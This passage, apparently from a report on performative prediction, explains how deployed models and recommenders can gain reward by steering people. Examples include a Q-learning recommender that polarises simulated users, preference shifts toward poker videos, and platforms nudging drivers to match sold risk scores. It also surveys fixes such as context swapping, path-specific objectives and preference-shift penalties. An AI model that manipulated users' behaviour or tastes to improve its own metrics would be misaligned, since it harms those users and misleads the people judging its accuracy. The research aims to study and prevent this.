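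The equation holds for any two models because it only adds and subtracts the same quantity. Suppose the gym now shows 0.5 and is considering showing 0. Half of the current members stay, so a forecast of 0 has an error of 0.50 on their records, which is the learning term. After the switch only a fifth would stay, which would lower the error to 0.20, so the steering term is −0.30. The new forecast has twice the error of the old one on existing data, and it does better after the switch only because it changes how many members stay.

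A negative steering term does not prove that anyone has been harmed. If a delivery firm tells a customer it expects her to be home at four o'clock, she may stay in to get the parcel, which makes the prediction more accurate without harming her. The term can also be positive for a beneficial model, as when the hospital's phone calls keep flagged patients well and so make its predictions look wrong. A manager who judged the model by its error after deployment might scrap it even though it was helping patients.

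### Stable points and performative optima

A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that arise while the first is in use. A performative optimum is a model with the lowest performative risk. For the gym, 0.5 is the stable point, while 0 and 1 are optima. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a firm collects there give it no reason to change the model, even if a different model would have a smaller loss once deployed.

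Ordinary retraining moves the gym's forecast toward the stable point, 0.5. If the app starts by showing 0.9, 74% of members stay. The forecast with the smallest squared error on those records is the share who stayed, so the retrained model shows 0.74. Then 64.4% stay and the next forecast is 0.644, followed by 0.586. Each round multiplies the forecast's distance from 0.5 by 0.6, and after ten rounds the forecast is 0.502.

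Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain a theorem by Juan Perdomo and his co-authors that gives conditions under which retraining works. Let $\epsilon$ measure how far the data move when the model's settings change by one unit, $\gamma$ how strongly the loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. Retraining converges to a single stable point if $\epsilon < \gamma/\beta$, and each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. For the gym, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2 and $\epsilon$ is 0.6, so the theorem gives the same factor of 0.6.

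As retraining moves the gym's forecast from 0.9 to 0.74 and then 0.644, the error after deployment rises from 0.218 to 0.238 and then 0.246, even though each new model comes closer to the truth. A team that watched only the error might abandon retraining and try nearby forecasts instead. It would find an error of 0.226 for 0.85 and 0.210 for 0.95, choose 0.95, and keep raising the forecast until it reached 1. If it had started below 0.5, the same procedure would have lowered the forecast to 0.

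Two stable points can have the same expected loss but lead to very different outcomes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a bank run, which readers use when deciding whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each come true. Under the paper's formula, retraining gradually moves a forecast just below 0.6 down to 0.1 and one just above 0.6 up to 0.9. The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both honest and both have an expected squared error of 0.09, but the bank probably survives under the first and probably suffers a run under the second.

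### How strong the response has to be

The gym's members respond strongly, since each extra percentage point in the forecast keeps another 0.6% of them. To see how much this matters, replace 0.6 with a response strength $k$ and keep 0.5 as the forecast that comes true:

$$q(p) = 0.5 + k(p - 0.5)$$

The expected squared error is then

$$0.25 + (1 - 2k)(p - 0.5)^2$$

If $k$ is below 0.5, the honest forecast has the smallest error. At exactly 0.5, every forecast has an error of 0.25, and above 0.5, the most extreme forecasts have the smallest error. Moving the forecast a distance $d$ from the middle moves the true share by $kd$. This reduces the variance by $k^2d^2$, but it also leaves a gap of $(1-k)d$ between the forecast and the true share, which adds $(1-k)^2d^2$ to the error. The two effects cancel when $k = 0.5$.

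The calculation depends on the honest forecast being exactly in the middle, so a value of $k$ below 0.5 is not always safe. Suppose the honest forecast is 0.8 and $k$ is only 0.2, so that $q(p) = 0.64 + 0.2p$. If the gym forecasts 0.9, 82% of members stay. That forecast is 8 percentage points too high, but its error is 0.154, slightly lower than the honest forecast's 0.160.

Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with the same kind of straight-line response. For response strengths $k$ up to 0.5, the forecast with the best expected score can differ from the true probability by as much as half of $k$, which is 10 percentage points for $k = 0.2$ and 25 for $k = 0.5$. With stronger responses, the largest possible gap shrinks because the true probability follows the forecast more closely. At $k = 1$, people do whatever the app predicts, so every forecast comes true, and forecasts of 0 and 1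 have no error.

### When past data remove the incentive

Ordinary training on finished records, which Hardt and colleagues call ex-ante optimisation, doesn't reward steering, because a model's scores can't change those records. This holds only if the developer compares all candidate models on the same records and nobody chooses between them based on their results after launch.

A/B testing can bring the incentive back. Suppose the gym shows 0.5 to one random half of its new members and 0 to the other half. A developer can calculate the error of each forecast in both groups, including the group that never saw it:

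| | Error among members shown 0.5 | Error among members shown 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Forecast of 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The usual test evaluates each forecast only among the people who saw it, so it compares 0.25 with 0.20 and picks the forecast of 0. The bottom row gives a reason for suspicion, because the same forecast does far better among the people who saw it (0.20) than among those who didn't (0.50). That difference is the steering term from earlier. Randomly assigning the groups also rules out the explanation that members simply changed between seasons.

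Any developer who runs an A/B test can do this by having each model also score the people who see the other model's scores, without showing them the extra scores. The comparison needs large groups, and it becomes less reliable if members of one group influence the other, for instance by comparing forecasts in the changing room. A firm can still use A/B tests without rewarding steering. The gym, for example, could run one to find out whether a forecast makes people quit, as long as it doesn't automatically keep the version with the smaller error.

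Developers can create the same incentive to steer people without a live test if they model how people respond to predictions and then choose the predictions with the lowest expected error. Choosing models by a result other than accuracy also creates this incentive. Hardt and colleagues note that the distinction between learning and steering applies to any objective. For example, a shop that tests two recommendation models and keeps the one with higher sales is selecting for influence on purchases. This is probably more common than choosing models for their accuracy after deployment.

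How much a firm can gain from this depends on its performative power, $P$, the largest average change in people's data that it could cause by changing its algorithm. Hardt and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta_{\text{past data}}) \le \mathrm{PR}(\theta_{\text{optimum}}) + 4L_zP$$

Here $L_z$ measures how quickly the loss can change as the data change. If $P$ is small, a model trained on past data is nearly as good as the best possible one, so steering gains little. In their model of a market in which many firms share the same users equally, the outcome approaches a stable point as the number of firms grows. If the firms collude, they regain the power of a monopoly and can jointly steer people.

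### Making predictions look better by changing behaviour

Firms that sell predictions have a direct reason to care about accuracy. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, argue that an internet platform could predict what its users will do and then push them towards the prediction. In their example, a ride-sharing or social media platform wants to sell drivers' risk scores to an insurance company. It predicts how often each driver in a sample will use its app while driving over the next week. During the week, it varies the number and type of notifications to bring each driver's behavior closer to the prediction. It then shows the insurer how accurate the predictions were.

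With the platform's interference, the expected squared error becomes

$$\tilde{\sigma}^2 + (\text{effect} + \text{bias})^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{f})$$

The first term is the unpredictable variation between drivers under the notifications. The bias is the true average without interference minus the model's average prediction, and the effect is the average change the notifications cause. The last term is the error from training on a limited sample.

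Suppose the model predicts 10 uses an hour for drivers whose true average is 7, with a variance of 4, and the training sample is large enough to make the last term negligible. The bias is −3, so the error is $4 + 9 = 13$. If extra notifications raise the average by 3, the error falls to 4. Notifications that made drivers behave more alike would reduce it further. Raising the average by more than 6 would make the predictions worse than if the platform had sent no extra notifications.

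The insurer wants careful drivers, but in this case the platform improves its sales pitch by making drivers more dangerous. An insurer that buys the scores may then find they predict poorly for drivers the platform isn't influencing. Shmueli and Tafti think the insurer's own A/B tests are unlikely to expose the scheme, because randomisation spreads the affected drivers across both groups and the effect cancels out. They advise customers to get the prediction error measured before any interference. An insurer could also test the scores on a group of drivers without telling the platform who they are.

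Shmueli and Tafti give reasons to think that platforms have the means and a motive to do this, but they don't claim to offer new evidence that platforms do it, and the ride-sharing case is fictitious. Facebook has offered advertisers a service that predicts customers' loyalty, and the law professor Frank Pasquale worried that the company would gain financially from making those predictions come true. A 2014 experiment on emotional contagion suggests that Facebook could also influence users' moods. But neither example shows a firm pushing people towards its predictions to make the predictions look accurate. To prove that, an investigator would need something like internal logs showing that the choice of notification depended on an earlier prediction.

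The computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly claims that systems built to maximise clicks make people more predictable by changing their preferences. He suggests that people with extreme political views are easier to predict. The experiment on X's feed is evidence that a ranking can shift political views, but it doesn't show whether predictability played a part. A shop also has less reason than a seller of risk scores to make people predictable, because it will usually earn more by getting them to buy than by getting them to match a forecast.

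### Can a different scoring rule fix this?

Squared error can reward dishonest forecasts when forecasts affect outcomes. A scoring rule grades a forecast against what then happens, and it is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what she believes. Squared error and logarithmic loss, the usual loss for training language models, are both strictly proper when forecasts don't affect outcomes. With $q$ fixed, the variance term in expected squared error is the same whatever she reports, so she can improve her expected score only by closing the gap between her forecast and $q$.

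Oesterheld and colleagues show that this guarantee fails when forecasts affect outcomes. For every strictly proper rule, they construct a response in which exactly one forecast comes true but a different forecast scores better. If the response is instead drawn at random from a suitably broad range of smooth responses, the chance that the best-scoring forecast will also come true is zero, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability.

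With only two outcomes, such as staying or leaving, a designer who knows a limit on how strongly people respond to forecasts can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as she likes. The rule has to penalize errors exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. A model trained this way might predict badly wherever the penalties were small. With three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reaches a similar negative result for two outcomes, then shows that adding audits allows a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

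Another repair is to score only the gap. Boeken and colleagues estimate it from a group of $n$ people who see the same forecast $p$, of whom a share $\hat{p}$ have the outcome:

$$(\hat{p} - p)^2 - \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n-1}$$

The second term corrects for chance differences between $\hat{p}$ and the true probability. If the gym shows 1,000 members a forecast of 0 and 200 stay, the estimate is about 0.04. If it shows them 0.5 and 500 stay, the estimate is practically zero, so the honest forecast now scores better. The estimate is easy to compute when everyone sees the same number. A model with many features may give almost everyone a different score, and then the developer has to group similar people, which adds some error.

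In other cases no single forecast can be right, so the forecaster has to make conditional ones. Suppose 60% of a group of patients would return to hospital if no nurse called them, and 20% if one did. The hospital calls everyone with a score above 0.5. A score of 0.6 triggers a call, which reduces the risk to 0.2, while a score of 0.2 triggers no call and leaves the risk at 0.6. The hospital can instead ask the model for the risk with a call and the risk without one. Boeken and colleagues show that such forecasts are well defined if the score affects the outcome only through the action. That may be true of a score that only nurses see, but it isn't true of the gym's scores, because members react to the number itself.

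Even with conditional forecasts, scoring accuracy can reward lying about the option nobody takes. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and the decision maker takes whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster gets an expected squared error of 0.25. If she claims that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision maker picks the worse one, her error falls to about 0.19, and nobody finds out that she lied. One solution is to reward her for how well the decision turns out, with a bonus for accuracy too small to change her advice. This aligns her interests with the decision maker's, which would be fine for a hospital that wants its patients well, but at a betting firm that measures success by its customers' losses, it would reward steering them to lose more.

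The simplest fix is to stop choosing forecasts by what happens after people see them. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend methods that treat the observed outcomes as fixed while looking for a better forecast, such as ordinary retraining. Prediction markets can have a similar effect if each trader is too small to move the overall forecast much, because then no trader gains by steering. These methods lead to forecasts that roughly come true, but when several forecasts would do so, as with the bank, the starting point can determine which one results. Fybish and Susnjak describe a dispute over whether developers should use forecasts' effects on people for good or try to cancel them out. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi finds both views unsatisfactory, since the first can make forecasts less credible and the second can throw away real benefits. A newspaper that could choose between the two honest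 forecasts for the bank would have good reason, separate from the loss function, to publish 0.1.

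## Limiting steering in systems that learn over time

The gym's app showed each new member a single forecast, so it had only one chance to influence her. A video or news app chooses what to show each day and learns from the results. If developers train it to maximize clicks over a month, it can get more of them by changing what a person likes, since the change affects all her later choices.

### How changing someone's tastes can pay

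Suppose an app shows a user one video a day, about either gardening or poker. She clicks on a gardening video with probability 0.5, whatever she has seen before. Her probability of clicking on a poker video starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 with each one she is shown, up to a maximum of 0.8.

A system that predicts only the next click compares a 0.5 chance of a click on gardening with a 0.2 chance on poker. It shows gardening every day, which brings in an average of 15 clicks over 30 days. Showing only poker would bring in an average of 2.7 clicks over the first six days and 0.8 a day after that, for a total of 21.9. Poker would catch up with gardening on the seventh day and be ahead from the eighth.

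Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its total reward over many steps:

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, such as 1 for a click, and $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps that count. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. At 0, only the next click matters, and at 1, all clicks within the horizon matter equally.

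A common method called Q-learning estimates the value of each action as its immediate reward plus the best total the system can expect afterwards. With a 30-day horizon and $\gamma = 1$, these are the values on the first day:

| First video | Expected clicks today | Best expected total for the other 29 days | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 0.5 | 21.1 | 21.6 |
| Poker | 0.2 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

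The system therefore shows the user poker videos. To do this, it needs only records in which people who had seen more poker videos clicked on them more often, and no concept of taste. By the end of the month she clicks on 80% of the poker videos, so anyone who looks at her recent history will think the app knows her well. The system has caused a preference shift, a change in what a person wants that results from what a system has shown her.

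This way of training is in commercial use. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement, with notable work by YouTube and Meta.

### How an outer loop can reveal a hidden incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether developers can avoid the problem by rewarding a system only for the next click. The paper calls an incentive hidden if a system could improve its results by changing its users but its learning method keeps it from detecting this.

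One of their tests is a game that a learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the learner should defect. In a second test, a system predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Zero is the best prediction for each, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict in the next round.

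Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests by ignoring the future gain. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Large populations often failed the tests, although the reward had not changed. Learners that happened to cooperate did better over several rounds, so the outer loop copied them.

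Large populations sometimes failed even when the outer loop compared them after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happens because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to be in the row of the table with higher rewards.

They also built a toy news recommender in which users become more interested in the topics they see and more loyal if they like the top article. With the outer loop, the system became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type of user was left. The outer loop increased these shifts only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Among less accurate ones, the shifts were smaller with the outer loop than with ordinary training.

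A company may have an outer loop without knowing it, for instance if a product team tries several next-click models and keeps the one with the best monthly retention. The team could check for unwanted effects by also comparing how much users' interests drift under each model.

### A recommender that polarises its simulated users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) gave a Q-learning system a direct opportunity to change users' politics. In each episode, it made 30 recommendations to one simulated user and chose a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source for each. It trained on five types of user. The strongly left-wing type, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on anything else.

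In the simulation, showing a user an article from the opposing side also made her more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people, though they describe their version as greatly simplified.

With a left-wing user, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the episode inferring what she liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed her right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked on, and in the second half it showed her left-wing ones, which she now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but it gave centrists what they already liked, because it had no useful way to change them. The same strategy appeared with types of user that were not in the training data.

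Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned strategy with a simple hand-written rule, which recommends at random for the first third of the episode and then sticks with the source that has done best. The rule earned a similar number of clicks. The learned strategy therefore polarised people for very little gain, yet the system arrived at this strategy every time they retrained it.

They used basic Q-learning because it provably approaches the best strategy, whereas the neural-network version that companies use might not have found it. Their result is therefore good evidence about which strategy yields the most reward in the simulated world, but weaker evidence about what a commercial system would learn.

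The definition of user tampering suggests an audit. The auditor trains a second version of the system in a simulation where recommendations don't affect users' preferences, then compares the two versions. If they recommend different things in the same situation, the first version is exploiting its effect on users.

### What is known about real users

In all these studies, the researchers decided that recommendations would change simulated users' tastes and wrote the rule for how. The results show that a learning system can find and exploit such a rule, but not whether real people's tastes follow it. Real people also hear from friends, get bored and sometimes resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their own preferences, but this work is also theoretical.

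In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much systems influence people's preferences in undesirable ways in practice. The field experiments on social media feeds described earlier fill part of this gap, but they didn't test whether a system had learned to change people because doing so would help it meet its objective later.

To test that, a platform could randomly assign users to a system trained on either the next click or a month of clicks. It would also need to ask people about their interests outside the app, at the start and after several months. If the second group's interests moved further than the first's, and towards topics that bring in more clicks, that would be much better evidence than any simulation.

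### Shortening the horizon

In the poker example, a horizon of less than a week removes the reward for changing the user's tastes. A short horizon can also prevent a system from learning any form of influence that takes many steps. But the system then can't learn useful long-term plans either, such as a sequence of lessons in which the first few are dull.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that short horizons can also cause harm. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people trust later recommendations less. A system that looks only one step ahead will always choose it, while one with a longer horizon can learn that clickbait lowers its total reward. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But the paper also proves, for a simple class of cases, that a long enough horizon will reward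 changing someone's preferences whenever the average reward afterwards is higher than the best available without the change. The poker example meets this condition, because the average reward is 0.8 after the change and at most 0.5 without it.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system has a short horizon. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning on their game with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop, and in three of five runs it still cooperated 80–90% of the time. It had repeated its own moves so often that it credited its current cooperation with rewards produced by its earlier cooperation. Developers should therefore test a system's behavior as well as check its settings.

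### Swapping users between models

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, in which several learners rotate through several copies of an environment. In the video app, each model would get a different group of users every day. If a model showed poker on Monday, the benefit would go to whichever model got those users on Tuesday, so the outer loop would be less likely to select the first model.

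In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary learners, except in small populations that the outer loop compared very often. Ten learners compared after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran a version of that simulation 100 times, which helped explain why. Swapping slowed learning at first, so users' interests changed less. Later it made the recommenders more accurate. An accurate recommender shows users the same topics more often, which in this simulation makes users like those topics more, so their interests eventually drifted further than they had without swapping.

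### Penalising departures from a baseline

Another approach is to measure preference shifts and penalize the system for them. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues first train a model on past records to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then compare the predicted preferences with two baselines they consider safe: the user's initial preferences and those she would develop if the app showed her items at random.

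Let $x_t$ describe the item the user picks at step $t$ and $u_t$ her preferences, so that $u_t^\top x_t$ is how much she gets out of it. The adjusted objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(u_t^\top x_t + \nu_1\, u_0^\top x_t + \nu_2\, (u_t^{\text{random}})^\top x_t\big)\Big]$$

The first term measures ordinary engagement. The other two score the same items by the user's initial preferences and by the preferences she would have had with random recommendations. An item that appeals only to tastes the system has created scores high on the first term and low on the other two. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much those two terms count, and the researchers gave all three terms equal weight.

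They tested the method on simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. Users in some parts of the circle made more predictable choices, which gave the system a reason to move people there. The table shows the average totals when the researchers knew exactly how the users' preferences changed:

| System | Engagement | Valued by starting preferences | Valued by preferences under random recommendations |
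|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement from items that users would not have valued on either baseline. The penalty corrected this but cut engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but it would probably matter to a company that depends on advertising.

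A real developer would have to estimate how preferences change. When the researchers trained an unpenalised system on their learned model of the users, the system's estimated combined score under that model was 7.17, but its true score was 3.36. For the penalised system, the estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. The estimates ranked the systems correctly, but the harmful system's estimate was more than twice its true score, so they aren't a reliable way to decide whether a system is safe enough. The method also needs a formula for how preferences lead to choices, which is difficult to get right for real people.

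*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes firm limits instead of a penalty. It sets a budget for how far a system may shift a person's preferences in total, relative to a baseline, and a cap on the shift in any single step. In the poker example, a cap of 0.05 a day would rule out every poker video until the probability reached its maximum. The budget is meant to catch a system that shifts people slowly enough to stay under the cap. But someone who develops a sudden passion for chess videos could use up her budget in a week.

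### Ignoring gains from changed preferences

Farquhar and colleagues instead remove the system's reward for shifting preferences, but do not penalise it for doing so. They call part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what a good outcome would be and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A path-specific objective gives a system credit for the effects of its actions except those that pass through the delicate part.

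In one example, a robot tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a man is standing on the short path. An ordinary learner pushes him into a river and takes the short path. Under the path-specific objective, the designers calculate each reward as if he were still on the path, so the robot gains nothing by pushing him and goes the long way. If he falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path, because it can still respond to changes it had no incentive to cause.

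For the video app, the calculation holds the user's current tastes fixed when it adds up future clicks. Thirty poker videos then count as $30 \times 0.2 = 6$ clicks and thirty gardening videos count as 15, so the app shows gardening. If a friend teaches the user poker and she starts clicking on 60% of the poker videos, the app can switch to showing her poker.

But once it starts showing her poker every day, the probability will rise from 0.6 to 0.8, even though the app's calculation gives it no credit for causing the rise. Interests also drifted in the news simulation, and did so somewhat even with random recommendations. Path-specific objectives slowed the change without noticeably reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to the training time. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is only safe if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that accidental influence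 is unlikely to do harm. That is difficult to prove for anyone's tastes or beliefs.

The method also needs a causal model of how recommendations, preferences and clicks affect each other. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effects the method depends on, so developers have to add assumptions or work in a simulation.

### Who chooses the baseline

Suppose the earlier example involved Spanish lessons instead of poker. The user rarely clicks on the first lesson, but each one makes the next more rewarding, and after a month she studies almost every day. The numbers are the same, but most people would now say that the app had helped her. Carroll and colleagues make the same point in their 2024 paper, where changing an example's story but not its mathematics can make the influence seem welcome.

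They examine eight ways to decide whose preferences count when a person changes, and find problems with all of them:

| Preferences used to judge the system | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | Can reward shifting her towards tastes that are easier to satisfy |
| Those she has at the end | Ignores her earlier objections completely |
| Those she had at the start | Can hold her to old wishes after she has changed her mind |
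| Those she would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her do better than that, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Those she has at each moment, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | May permit almost nothing except inaction |
| Those she has now, looking only one step ahead | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
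| All those she could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as good as no system | Inaction may be the only option that passes |

The last rule allows a system to influence people only if the result is acceptable under every set of preferences. It would stop the poker videos if the alternative was gardening, because the user initially prefers gardening to poker. But it would stop the Spanish lessons for the same reason. To treat them differently, the app would need evidence that she had always wanted to learn Spanish, and her clicks don't provide it.

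*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that this is a general problem, because behaviour is a poor guide to second-order desires, the desires people want to have. It draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that people's choices alone don't reveal their preferences. A person may watch a video only because it caught her eye. A baseline that developers estimate from clicks has the same defect, however carefully they calculate it.

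Random recommendations are a questionable baseline too. Nobody's tastes develop naturally under a random feed, and the feed's contents depend on the catalogue. If a site adds thousands of poker videos, the "natural" preferences under this baseline will move towards poker. Using the site's current algorithm as the baseline would be worse, since any shift that algorithm already causes would count as zero. *Constructive Alignment* adds that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development. A teenager's tastes, for instance, would probably change a lot in a year without any app.

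A company has an interest in choosing a lenient baseline, so it shouldn't make the choice alone. It could ask users from time to time which interests they would like to develop or get away from, and let them change their answers. Their answers won't settle every case. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some anyway. Still, the assistant has her earlier wish to weigh against the new one. If its developers had trained it only to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about her health.

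### Testing the mental-state penalty

Pfau and Jung give no formula for their proposed penalty on predictions that vary with a user's mental state. The simplest version adds a squared difference to the loss for each user:

$$\lambda\,\big(h(\mathbf{x}_{\text{calm}}) - h(\mathbf{x}_{\text{distressed}})\big)^2$$

Suppose the gym's model gives a member a 0.30 chance of accepting a twelve-month contract when she is calm and 0.55 when she is distressed. The difference is 0.25, so the penalty adds 0.0625 times its weight $\lambda$. If both scores are correct and she spends half her time in each state, training with squared error will shrink the gap to $0.25/(1 + 4\lambda)$:

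| Weight $\lambda$ | Score when calm | Score when distressed | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.550 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.363 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.010 |
| Very large | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.016 |

The penalty reduces accuracy only slightly, since the squared error without it is already about 0.229. Whether it protects her depends on what the gym does with the score. If the gym sends an offer whenever the score is above 0.5, any of these weights stops the offers, which she used to get only when she was distressed. With a cut-off of 0.4 and a very large weight, she gets offers all the time, including when she is distressed and still 55% likely to accept.

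The penalty also compares each person only with herself. With a very large weight, someone distressed 90% of the time would get a score of 0.525 in both states, and someone distressed 10% of the time would get 0.325. If the features reveal how often a member is distressed, the model can still send most of its offers to the members who are distressed most often. The penalty would not address the poker videos either, because they change the user's tastes whether she is calm or not.

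The penalty also needs data on members' moods, which is hard to reconcile with Pfau and Jung's rule against psychological labels. The gym could comply with the rule's wording by using the data only to compare scores. It might ask a few hundred volunteers to keep a mood diary, train the model with their data and then delete the diaries. For contract offers, an easier solution is to send them on the same day every month. The timing then can't depend on anyone's mood, so the gym doesn't need mood data.

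## Deciding who sees the score and how it is presented

A gym that sends its contract offers on the same day every month cannot time them to a member's mood, but someone still has to decide whether to show her score to her, her trainer or nobody, and in what form. The earlier example assumed that a high forecast would keep members coming. Experiments with films, jokes, songs and dating give a better idea of how much seeing a score influences real people.

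### Predicted ratings as anchors

Film sites often show visitors a predicted rating for a film right beside the place where they enter their own. Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing*, tested on the film site MovieLens whether the prediction affects the rating people give. As Sami (2009) explains in *Explanations and Interface Variations*, a set of lecture slides, they randomly raised some predictions, lowered others and left the rest alone. People's ratings moved in the same direction as the change. Their opinions were unsettled enough to be influenced, since people who rated a film a second time gave the same rating only about 60% of the time. Users could, however, detect a system that manipulated its predictions.

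Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences*, found the same tendency when people rated television programmes straight after watching them. They describe the displayed rating as an anchor, a starting figure that pulls a person's own estimate towards it. The pull grew in proportion to how much the displayed rating was distorted. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so people weren't just repeating the last number they had seen.

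The same team later asked whether a better display could remove the effect. For *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (2019), they built a system that predicted how participants would rate jokes, then showed some predictions one star too high and others one star too low. They tried seven displays, and this is how far apart the ratings ended up:

| Display | Ratings after raised predictions minus ratings after lowered ones |
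|---|---|
| Two options only | 0.45 stars |
| Bar, vague | 0.48 |
| Bar, precise | 0.49 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Number, vague | 0.77 |
| Number, precise | 0.80 |

The distorted predictions were two stars apart, so a precise number moved people's ratings by about 0.4 stars for every star of error. Even the weakest display moved them by 0.22.

When a displayed prediction pulls ratings toward it, the system also looks more accurate than it is. Suppose a user would have given a joke 3 stars, but she sees a prediction of 4 and gives it 3.4. The site records an error of 0.6 stars when its real error was 1. If ordinary mistakes pull ratings as strongly as deliberate ones, every recorded error is 40% smaller than the real one, and the average squared error is 64% smaller. This is the steering term from the section on loss functions, and it arises here even if nobody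 intends it. A site can avoid overstating its accuracy by asking for the rating before showing the prediction, or by hiding predictions from a random share of users and measuring accuracy only on them.

Anchoring also affects what people will pay. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* describes three experiments in which students said how much they would pay for songs. In the first, the star ratings were random, but participants believed that a system had based them on their tastes. Adomavicius (2018), in *How Digital Recommendation Engines Shape Consumer Preferences*, reports that each extra star raised the amount participants would pay by 12–17%. In the second experiment, which used real predictions with added errors, each star raised it by 10–13%. In the third, everyone had to listen to a sample before naming a price, and each random star still added 8–12%.

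That last result is the most surprising, because a person who has just heard a song shouldn't need a system to tell her whether she liked it. People's own taste still counted for more, though. According to the online appendix to *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, an extra star of real predicted liking raised the price they would pay about four times as much as an extra random star did. The appendix also gives no sign that the effect wore off as people worked through the songs.

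Displayed predictions have swayed people's judgements in studies of films, television, jokes and songs. However, much of this work comes from researchers at the University of Minnesota, and the song experiments had only 169 participants in total. The evidence therefore supports the general effect more strongly than it supports an exact figure, such as a shop earning 12% more per star.

### False matches and implied labels

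In 2014 the dating site OkCupid announced on its blog that it had lied to some users about their compatibility. The site normally calculated a match percentage from people's answers to questions. It took pairs with a true match of 30% and told some of them that it was 90%, and it told some good matches that they were bad. It then counted how often a first message led to a conversation of at least four messages:

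| True match | Shown 30% | Shown 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

For badly matched pairs, showing the false percentage raised the rate by 7 points. Being a good match raised it by 6 when the displayed percentage was low. The displayed percentage therefore mattered about as much as whatever it was meant to measure, at least for the first few messages. The company deliberately and secretly planted a false belief, which is manipulation on almost any account, even though it later told the users their correct scores. The result is weaker as evidence because it comes from a company's blog rather than a peer-reviewed paper, and because four messages are a poor measure of whether two people were glad they met.

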